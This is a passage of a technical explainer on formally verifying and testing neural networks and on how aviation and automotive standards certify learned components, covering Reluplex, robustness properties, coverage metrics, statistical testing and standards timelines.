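Reluplex gives each unit two variables, for its values before and after ReLU, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy ReLU. It starts with a guess for every variable, then repeatedly corrects one that is outside its limits or inconsistent with the other variable in its pair. It splits the problem into cases for a unit only after correcting that unit five times. The limits in each case often determine which case applies to other units too, and splitting on about a tenth of the units was usually enough.

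The number of cases therefore stayed far below the theoretical maximum of 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) for 300 units. For property 3, Reluplex made about 52,000 splits across 42 networks and finished in less than eight hours. Property 1 took more than four days. Reluplex also solved all eight simpler problems, while the best of five existing solvers solved three.

| Property | Networks on which Reluplex proved it | Counterexample found | No answer in time |
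|---|---|---|---|
| 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4: if the intruder is directly ahead, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 for each | 0 | 0 |
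| 7: if the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: if it is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that again or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier found inputs that violated Property 2 on 35 networks. People could examine these inputs, and the failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may get a poor score for "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the property. The seL4 proof had similarly led to hundreds of changes in the kernel's specifications.

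Engineers could write these properties because each input is a physical quantity with a name and a unit. Someone who knows about flying can define "directly ahead" using those quantities, but nobody can define "pedestrian" using three million brightness values. The engineers also had the old table as a guide to what the networks should do.

The proofs cover only the step from the five measurements to the advice. They do not cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance, a problem like the one at Thule. They also don't show that two aircraft never collide, because that depends on how the aircraft move after each piece of advice and what the next advice will be. A proof about the whole encounter would also need a model of the other aircraft. If that model included every possible manoeuvre, a collision might always be possible and the proof would fail, but a model with too few might leave out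 the dangerous case.

For some networks that take images as input, researchers have found a way to state properties in terms of physical quantities. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers put a second trained network in front of it, which produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A property of the combined network can then refer to the aircraft's position. But a proof of that property covers only images that the second network can produce, and nobody has proved that real taxiways look like those images.

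### Local robustness

For most networks that work on pictures, people verify a much simpler property. A network is locally robust at an input x if small changes to x don't change its answer:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then the highest-scoring label for x′ is the same as for x.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ usually stands for the largest change in any single input number, and ε is the largest change allowed. Interest in the property grew after researchers found that changes too small for people to see could make an accurate classifier give a wrong label. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) says the property is popular because it is well defined even for images and text, where it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should do.

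A proof of local robustness covers far more inputs than any test could. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses small colour photographs with 3,072 brightness values and lets each value change by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. Up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵, lie within those limits. They all look the same to a person, so the proof does not establish how the network handles a pedestrian who stands a little further to the left or wears a different coat.

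The formula also doesn't include the right answer. If a detector mistakes a life-size poster for a pedestrian, and makes the same mistake on every picture in the neighbourhood, the proof still succeeds. Researchers therefore often require the network's label to match the correct one from a labelled example. The specification then covers a tiny neighbourhood around each labelled example instead of only the example.

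Requiring robustness everywhere can't close the remaining gaps, because any classifier that gives more than one label must fail to be robust somewhere. For example, a photograph of a pedestrian can be turned into one of an empty road in steps smaller than ε. If the network were robust at every step, the label could never change, so both photographs would get the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version of the property that allows the label to change if the network's confidence is low.

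### Properties that compare two runs

Global robustness avoids the problem with labels by limiting how much a numerical output can change. For every pair of inputs x and x′ in a chosen region:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

For the distance network, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 work because moving each input by at most 0.1 changes the distance between them by at most 0.2.

Such a proof limits what can happen between two tests, a limit Parnas found missing in software. Suppose someone tests the distance network at all 36 combinations of the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Every other permitted input is within 0.1 of one of these, so its output is within 0.2 of a tested output. For a network with thousands of inputs, however, a grid like this would be far too large to test.

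Fukuda and colleagues give the example of a cruise-control network, which should not brake much harder because a measurement has changed slightly. A verifier can check this by taking two copies of the network and searching for similar inputs that produce very different outputs. Treating the copies separately loses information, just as interval arithmetic did with x₁. Fukuda and colleagues therefore bound the difference between each unit and the same unit in the other copy, and split on whether that difference is positive or negative. On 817 problems, including some from ACAS Xu, this solved more than splitting on individual units did. The method is still incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

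Other properties also compare two runs. For example, a network that estimates how many records a database search will return should give a higher estimate for a wider search. Another property to check is whether two different networks give nearly the same output for every input in a region, which is useful to know before replacing one with the other.

### Writing the property for a verifier

VNN-COMP uses the VNN-LIB format, in which the user writes linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs and keeps the network in a separate file. The conditions must describe a counterexample rather than the property, so for the first property of the distance network they would specify two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output above 1.5. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise the format because it has no formally defined meaning, can refer to only one network at a time, and needs a couple of thousand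 lines to express the one-line formula for local robustness, even for a small image.

The second property of the distance network, y ≤ x₁ + x₂, is also awkward, because it relates an output to the inputs. The researchers who submitted the taxiway network had the same difficulty, and added connections that copied the inputs to the output layer, where the format could refer to them. This is harmless, but the verifier then checks a slightly different network from the one in use.

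Alberti and colleagues' platform, CAISAR, provides a more readable language and translates it for nine existing verification tools. In one example, they specify in nine lines that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs of five numbers between 0 and 1. CAISAR combines the two networks and the comparison into a single larger network, which ordinary verifiers can process.

A clearer language also helps with mistakes about what the numbers mean. Programs often rescale data before passing it to a network, and the network's file doesn't record this step. Suppose someone allows each brightness value to change by 1, thinking of a scale from 0 to 255, but the network expects values from 0 to 1. The property then covers every possible picture, and the verifier will almost certainly find a counterexample. It is more dangerous to use a change meant for the smaller scale when the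 network expects the larger one, because the verifier would then prove a property that covers almost nothing.

### How large the verified networks are

Seven tools competed in VNN-COMP in 2025. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won, as it had from 2021 to 2024. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark. In 2017, its problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the 2025 rules allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 problems.

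The benchmarks included networks of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice for avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR100 | Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generating pictures of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
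| VGGNet16 | Classifying larger photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, tests the limits of the tools. Some of its properties let only one pixel change, so its place on the list doesn't mean that a tool proved robustness to changes in the whole picture. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best verifiers can prove some properties, such as robustness, for networks with more than a million units, but that going beyond a few million is still difficult.

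A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has about 50 times as many as VGGNet16. The transformers in the ViT benchmark are a fairer comparison, because language models are transformers too. The same language model has about 92,000 times as many weights as the larger of those. To make even these networks manageable, the researchers who submitted them used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classified about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly.

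The difficulty depends on the number of layers as well as the number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated output limits for an artificial network with just over a billion weights by dividing the work between two graphics processors, but that network had only one hidden layer. In deeper networks, one of their methods used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate layers, and the errors grew rapidly. The limits for a four-layer network were off by between 2 and 6, and those for a six-layer network by more than 700. These limits were still correct, but they would be too loose to prove most properties. Their other method saved less memory but did not change the limits, and they used it to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR100 networks.

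With a language model, it is also difficult, again, to specify what to prove. Φ could be a list of requests, and Ψ could limit the probability of a particular next token. But most of what people want from an answer, such as truth or helpfulness, has no definition in terms of token probabilities.

The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP is an example of current verification work on text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Researchers reworded each such sentence in several ways, and the verifier must prove that the small network answers correctly throughout the region around the resulting lists. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which may turn a wording the researchers didn't think of into a list outside the region.

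### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers treat weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited precision, but the computer that runs the network rounds after nearly every operation. A proof may therefore rely on laws, such as (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), that fail on that computer.

Manino and colleagues give the example of softsign(x) = x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. It is easy to prove that softsign never falls as x rises over the real numbers. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, softsign(15) is 0.9375, while softsign(15.00000286…) is about 0.93749994. The output falls when the input rises, so the property is false for the program that runs. They add that rounding differences in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

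The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error and restarted part of the calculation when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Their ACAS Xu results are therefore strong evidence for the properties, but not proofs that a tool like Isabelle would accept. Some newer verifiers, including PyRAT, round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that rounding errors can't produce a false proof.

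An alternative is to verify the network's code, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight automatic verifiers for ordinary C programs. They wrote 912 test problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They do work on device drivers, so the difficulty lies in the large amount of rounded arithmetic in a network.

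A safety margin can allow for some rounding error. If a proof about real numbers gives y ≤ 1 and the system needs y ≤ 1.5, rounding doesn't matter as long as it changes y by less than 0.5. Showing this requires a bound on the rounding error for the chip in question. Kernel contracts would provide a bound for each operation, and interval arithmetic could carry these bounds through the network, though the overall bound would grow with every layer.

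### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

The verifiers described so far use no knowledge of how a network works, though such knowledge could make a proof much shorter. For example, the network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 can be verified by running all 10,000 inputs. Suppose researchers study the weights and find that the output is always the sum of two parts, one depending only on the first number and the other only on the second. They then need only 200 checks, one for each of the 100 values of each part. If each value is within 0.2 of the number it stands for, the output is within 0.4 of the true sum, and rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the right answer. With three numbers, the same approach would take 300 checks instead of a million.

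Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and found that shorter proofs were associated with a better understanding of how the models worked.

A trained network rarely follows a simple mechanism exactly, which makes the proof harder. The adding network's output might be the sum of the two parts plus a small remainder that depends on both numbers. The proof still works if the remainder is always below 0.1, because the total error then stays below 0.5. But someone has to prove that limit for all 10,000 inputs without knowing where the remainder comes from. In a network with many layers, such remainders can add up until the proof establishes very little.

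Conversely, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check claims about a mechanism. Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, they remove units one by one, usually by setting their outputs to zero, and keep each removal that hardly changes the scores on some sample inputs. This procedure tests the circuit only on those samples, so it doesn't show what happens on the inputs between them.

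Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to match the full network throughout a neighbourhood of each sample x:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖circuit(x′) − network(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

To prove this, they joined the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input and passed it to α,β-CROWN. They ran both methods 100 times on each of four networks for images. The table shows how many of the circuits found by sampling met the condition. All the circuits found with the verifier met it, because the method keeps only removals that the verifier has approved. Sizes are in units for handwritten digits and in groups of units, called filters, for the other three:

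| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition | Average size: sampling | Average size: verifier | Average time with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiways | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it produced failed to match the network on some inputs close to the samples. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. So a sampled circuit can be a poor guide to what the network does, even on inputs that look the same as the samples to a person.

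A circuit that meets the condition may still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy circuit with three parts. The first computes the right answer, and the other two cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps both, even though removing them together would do no harm. Hadad and colleagues also describe slower methods that avoid this problem and, in some runs, find the smallest possible circuit.

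A verified circuit can also replace the network in later proofs. If the circuit's output never exceeds 1.3 in some region and the network's output differs from it by at most 0.1 there, the network's output never exceeds 1.4. This saves work only if people want to prove several properties, because the verifier must first analyse the full network to verify the circuit. The method therefore works only on networks small enough for the verifier to analyse, and Hadad and colleagues tested it on networks of the kind used in VNN-COMP. The verifier can confirm that 19 filters reproduce the network's scores near a given photograph, but a person still has to work out what those filters detect.

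## How is a learned component tested and certified?

A verifier needs a network small enough to analyse and a property that someone can write down. Many networks in use, such as large image classifiers, don't meet both conditions, and the National Academies concluded in 2025 that engineers have to rely on testing instead. A tester runs the component on chosen inputs and decides whether each output is right. If the component will be used in a car or an aircraft, an assessor must then decide whether the test results justify using it there.

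### Deciding whether an output is right

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. For a sorting program, a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. A pedestrian detector has no such oracle because nobody can write its postcondition. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker had already described this problem in 1982, when she called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or if working out the right answer takes too much effort.

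The usual substitute is a labelled test set, in which people have written down the right answer for each input. This oracle covers only the inputs in the set, and it is wrong wherever a label is wrong. The National Academies describe how people label pictures for object detectors by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The labellers may miss an object, misplace its box or choose the wrong name. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector scores 97%, so the set can't confirm that a detector is 99% accurate.

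A second system can also serve as an oracle. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. At least one network must be wrong on each of these inputs, and people need to check only these inputs.

This method misses any mistake that all the networks make. If two networks each misjudged 1% of pictures independently, both would be wrong on only 0.01%. But two networks trained without pictures of wheelchair users will probably fail on the same pictures. Programmers also tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers working separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

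### A metamorphic test that a wrong model passes

In metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, the tester runs one program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy a relation that must hold between correct outputs. The method requires neither labels nor a second system for comparison.

Suppose a network estimates the shortest walking distance d between two places in a town. Nobody has measured most of these distances, but the right answers must satisfy

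d(a, b) = d(b, a)

d(a, b) ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, b)

The first relation holds because people can walk the same route in either direction. The second holds because going through c is one way of getting from a to b, so the shortest route can't be longer. The table gives the answers of two networks, along with the true distances, which the tester doesn't know:

| Walk | True distance | Network A | Network B |
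|---|---|---|---|
| School to market | 5.0 km | 5.1 km | 1.0 km |
| Market to school | 5.0 km | 4.2 km | 1.0 km |
| School to library | 1.8 km | 1.8 km | 1.5 km |
| Library to market | 4.0 km | 4.0 km | 1.2 km |

Network A fails the first relation because 5.1 and 4.2 differ by more than any reasonable tolerance. The tester therefore knows, without measuring anything, that at least one of these answers is wrong. Network B passes both tests, since 1.0 = 1.0 and 1.0 ≤ 1.5 + 1.2, but its answers are much worse. It has learned to give the straight-line distance, which doesn't account for the river between the school and the market.

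Straight-line distances satisfy both relations for any three places, so more tests of this kind would never expose Network B, but measuring the walk from the school to the market once would. Metamorphic tests are therefore most useful alongside a labelled set. The relations can also be wrong. One-way streets make the first relation false for driving distances, so a tester who used it would report faults in a correct network.

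Researchers have applied the idea to networks that steer cars. If a program adds light rain to a photograph of a road, the correct steering angle should stay about the same. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes work by Tian and colleagues that searched for image changes like this that would exercise more of a driving network.

### Branch coverage and MC/DC

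An oracle judges individual outputs but doesn't tell a team whether it has run enough tests. For ordinary code, teams often measure coverage, which is the share of the program's parts that the tests have exercised. Take a hand-written rule for automatic braking:

```
if obstacle and (near or fast) then brake
```

Branch coverage requires at least one test in which the whole condition is true and one in which it is false. One test with a near obstacle at low speed and another with an empty road are enough. If the programmer typed the speed comparison the wrong way round, so that the program brakes when the obstacle is near or the car is slow, both tests still give the right result.

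A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay the same. For the correct rule, four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Test | Obstacle? | Near? | Fast? | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
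| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in nearness, and tests 3 and 4 only in speed. To show the effect of speed in the faulty program, a tester must also test an obstacle that is not near at both low and high speed. The faulty program brakes at low speed and carries on at high speed, so both tests fail. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

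Neither measure can reveal a condition that the programmer forgot to write. If the rule had no speed condition, tests could cover all of the code without including a fast car. Engineers in safety-critical fields therefore derive their tests from the requirements, then use coverage to look for code that those tests missed.

### Neuron coverage

A typical image classifier runs nearly the same code for every picture. When Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their networks, the tests covered 100% of the lines of Python code. They proposed instead measuring neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. The same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the units in any network. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full test set of 10,000 pictures covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units.

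*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains the measure by analogy with ordinary programs. Tests that run more of a program's statements are more likely to find a fault, so tests of a network should activate as many units as possible.

The two-unit network for the distance between two numbers shows a weakness in this reasoning. Suppose training had produced

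y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 5) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For the inputs 5 and 3, the first unit outputs 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, and for 3 and 5 the second unit outputs 2. Both answers are right, and the two tests give 100% neuron coverage. But for 9 and 3 the network returns 10 instead of 6. A hand-written branch containing the same formula would pass the same tests, so branch coverage has this weakness too. But a programmer writes a branch for a case that needs separate treatment, while a unit may not correspond to any case people would recognise.

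Researchers have proposed finer measures. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compared six and provided a tool that calculates them. The definitions below also draw on *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020):

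| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each unit above a threshold at least once |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of the range a unit had on the training data |
| Boundary coverage | Push each unit above and below that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each unit one of the k most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign coverage (modelled on MC/DC) | Show that a change of sign in one unit changes the sign of a unit in the next layer |

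If a unit's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce the outputs 1, 3 and 9 cover three of the five sections, or 60%.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether higher neuron coverage leads to better tests. They took existing algorithms that make small changes to a picture until the network misclassifies it, and added a reward for activating different units. Higher coverage went with worse tests on all three of the study's measures. The pictures revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the network's answers towards a few labels.

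Other studies mostly agree. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. The 2022 replication *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* found that searches guided by coverage were less effective at uncovering failures than searches that follow the slope of the network's loss. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* was more positive, finding that structural measures can usefully complement other kinds of measure, such as how much a test input differs from the training data. Low coverage may therefore still suggest that the tests are too alike, but these studies don't support treating high coverage as evidence that a network is safe.

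### How many tests without a failure?

Statistics gives a team another way to decide when it has tested enough. Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. The probability that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5% or less, a component that bad would rarely have passed, so a clean result supports a failure rate below p at 95% confidence. The number of tests follows from

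(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 tests, or about 30,000. If one test fails, the team needs about 47,000 tests in all to support the same claim.

The formula applies to any component, and the tester doesn't need to understand how the component works. But the tests must be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in less than 17 minutes, and they may all show the same street and the same few people. Retraining restarts the count, because the earlier successes came from a different network.

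The result is also an average over all inputs. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, so that a random set of 30,000 contains about 30 such pictures. If the detector gets all 30 right, the bound for wheelchair users is about 3/30, so it might still miss one in ten. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 for this group, the team would need 30,000 pictures of wheelchair users.

Aviation has much stricter targets. Regulators typically expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for 1,000 systems running side by side. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*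 (1993). They considered two ways to reduce the testing. The first, predicting future reliability from the rate at which testers find bugs, still required too much testing. The second, running several separately written programs, helps only if the programs fail independently, and establishing that for such rare failures would require another test too long to run.

Testing alone therefore falls far short of showing that ordinary code or a network meets the billion-hour target. For ordinary code, engineers can add other evidence by reading the code, tracing it to requirements and sometimes proving it correct.

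### When the inputs change

The bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the inputs in use. Suppose a detector fails on one picture in 100,000 in clear weather and on one in 100 in fog. A team tests it in a place where one picture in 1,000 shows fog, then sells it in a place where one in five does:

| | Share of foggy pictures | Overall failure rate |
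|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Use | 20% | about 1 in 500 |

The failure rate is now a hundred times higher, although the network is the same. The detector would have had about a 55% chance of passing 30,000 tests from the first place without a failure.

The National Academies describe three causes of such distribution shift. The training data may omit some of the conditions in which the system will work. The data may come from a simulation, as it often must for dangerous situations. Situations that were rare in training may also become common in use, as when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans uses an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Training makes this last problem worse because it can lower the average loss by increasing mistakes on rare cases while reducing them on common ones.

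An attacker who chooses the inputs can cause an extreme shift. The National Academies reported that image classifiers' accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70% on a well-established benchmark.

Ordinary code can also fail when its inputs change, as the F-22's computers did at the date line. But a reviewer could have found that fault by reading the subtraction in the code and asking what happens at 180 degrees longitude. To find out whether a network fails in fog, the team has to think of testing for fog and then collect pictures of it.

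### Tracing requirements to code

Testing can't establish the failure rates that aviation needs, so aviation standards don't require a measured failure rate for software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for how a team develops and checks the code. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). Level C requires tests to run every statement, Level B adds every decision, and Level A adds MC/DC. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, has a similar scale from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level, at which it highly recommends MC/DC.

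Both standards call for links in both directions between each requirement and its code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it is flying low with the landing gear up. The software requirement might be to set a warning after one second below 500 feet with the gear up. A more detailed requirement might be to check both conditions every 50 milliseconds and set the warning after both hold for 20 checks in a row. A reviewer comparing the code with this requirement can find a line that counts to 200 by mistake. If a line of code isn't linked to any requirement, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

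A network that finds the runway in a camera picture breaks this chain in the middle:

| Step | Gear warning | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| State what the system must do | Warn the crew if low with the gear up | Report the runway's position to within a stated error |
| Add detail until a programmer can write the code | Count 20 checks in a row | No equivalent, because training sets the weights |
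| Trace each part of the code to a requirement | The comparison with 20 belongs to the one-second rule | No single weight belongs to a requirement |
| Review the code against the detailed requirements | A person reads both | There is no detailed text to compare with the weights |
| Test against the requirements | Set the altitude and gear, and check the warning | Possible for pictures whose runway position is known |
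| Measure code coverage | Reveals untested logic | One picture runs nearly all of the code |

Some certification steps still apply to a learned component. Engineers can check that the program on the aircraft performs the same arithmetic as the trained model, within limits for rounding, and they can write conventional requirements for the ordinary code that loads and runs the weights.

A joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE identified the same gap. The committee wrote in its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that people design conventional software for other people to understand, whereas a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, which doesn't trace directly to what the aircraft needs. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, similarly told a conference of aviation authorities that it may be difficult to describe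 a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

### What engineers use instead

Standards bodies and regulators replace the missing steps with evidence about the conditions of use, the data and the system around the network.

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system may run, much like a routine's precondition. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and can set stricter error limits for the more dangerous ones. This prevents good results in easy scenarios from hiding bad results elsewhere.

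The data then partly replace the detailed requirements. For each scenario, engineers specify how much data the team must collect and what must vary in it, such as the colour, size and speed of other vehicles. They can estimate the amount from a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with more examples. Suppose the error rate is 4% with 10,000 examples and halves with each tenfold increase in examples. Reaching 1% would take a million examples, and reaching 0.01% about four trillion. At some point it takes less work to make the rest of the system tolerate the errors.

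The National Academies also want a separate team to collect the data for checking the network. If both teams used the same pictures, the check could miss a mistake the network learned in training. One classifier, for example, learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Test pictures with the same pattern would make it look accurate, but pictures with different backgrounds would reveal its reliance on snow.

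A run-time monitor checks the network or its inputs during use. One monitor can check whether the system is still inside its operating domain, and another can check for unfamiliar kinds of object. If a monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, move closer to get a better view or hand over control. The network can also help by outputting a confidence level, provided it is calibrated. For example, 99% of the predictions made with 99% confidence must be correct.

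A monitor is easy to build if it only compares the car's position with a map. Recognising fog takes a camera and often another trained network, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the car leaves its domain in one check out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 checks, it misses one of the 100 departures and raises 999 false alarms, so about 10 out of 11 alarms are false. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more departures.

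Unfamiliar objects are even harder for the monitor to detect. A network learns only the features of a picture that help with its training task. If a new kind of vehicle differs from the familiar ones in a feature the network never learned, the monitor may not detect the difference. Engineers can hold back some kinds of vehicle from training and test whether the monitor detects them, but the result is useful only if the unfamiliar objects that appear later resemble the ones held back. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

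A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument. Each claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians in rain", needs evidence and an explanation of how the evidence supports it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses this approach. A safety case makes assumptions visible, so a reviewer can ask where the images of rain came from. It doesn't supply missing data, and the argument may still omit the conditions that cause an accident.

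### The state of the standards in late 2026

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard. It describes properties that manufacturers can use to argue that their system poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't give details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

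ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. On October 7, it registered projects for two parts of a new international standard. One part will cover vocabulary and concepts, and the other, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, will cover general requirements. Registration comes early in the process, so carmakers will probably have to work with the 2024 document for some time. ISO has also been working since June on a separate report on ways to measure the safety of AI in vehicles, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

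EASA has published guidance but has no final rules specific to AI. The second issue of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It develops learning assurance, evidence that a team has controlled the data, training and testing well enough for the model to work on new inputs in its domain. EASA has already used its concept papers in certification projects by attaching special conditions to individual products. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments closed on August 12.

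A formal rule would go further than this guidance. EASA published its first proposal for one in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

ARP6983/ED-324, the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for learned components in aviation, is also unfinished. Its first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE had aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. The committee's slides then gave June 2026, and in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed it as a draft due on December 31. Supporting material, including worked use cases, is due in June 2027.

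According to the slides, the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will also exclude any component that needs a development assurance level above C. Level C is for components whose failure could seriously increase the crew's workload or reduce safety margins, and Levels A and B are for components whose failure would be more dangerous. A team therefore could not use the standard for a network whose error alone could cause a crash.

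### Is adapted certification good enough?

EASA argues that some AI systems reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. A runway detector that sometimes makes errors may still help a crew that would otherwise have no warning. Certification that demanded a detailed requirement for every part of the code would exclude such a system, even if it reduced accidents. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the output, without lowering the level of safety expected in aviation.

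Supporters can also point out that DO-178C never provided a measured failure rate of one in a billion. Like learning assurance, it relies on evidence about the process, and it is backed by long experience with software developed that way. But each step in DO-178C is designed to find a particular kind of human mistake in something people can read, such as a counter that runs to 200 instead of 20. Controls on data can find mislabelled pictures and missing scenarios, but they don't show what the network will do with an input nobody thought of. Learned components also lack a comparable record of service in critical roles.

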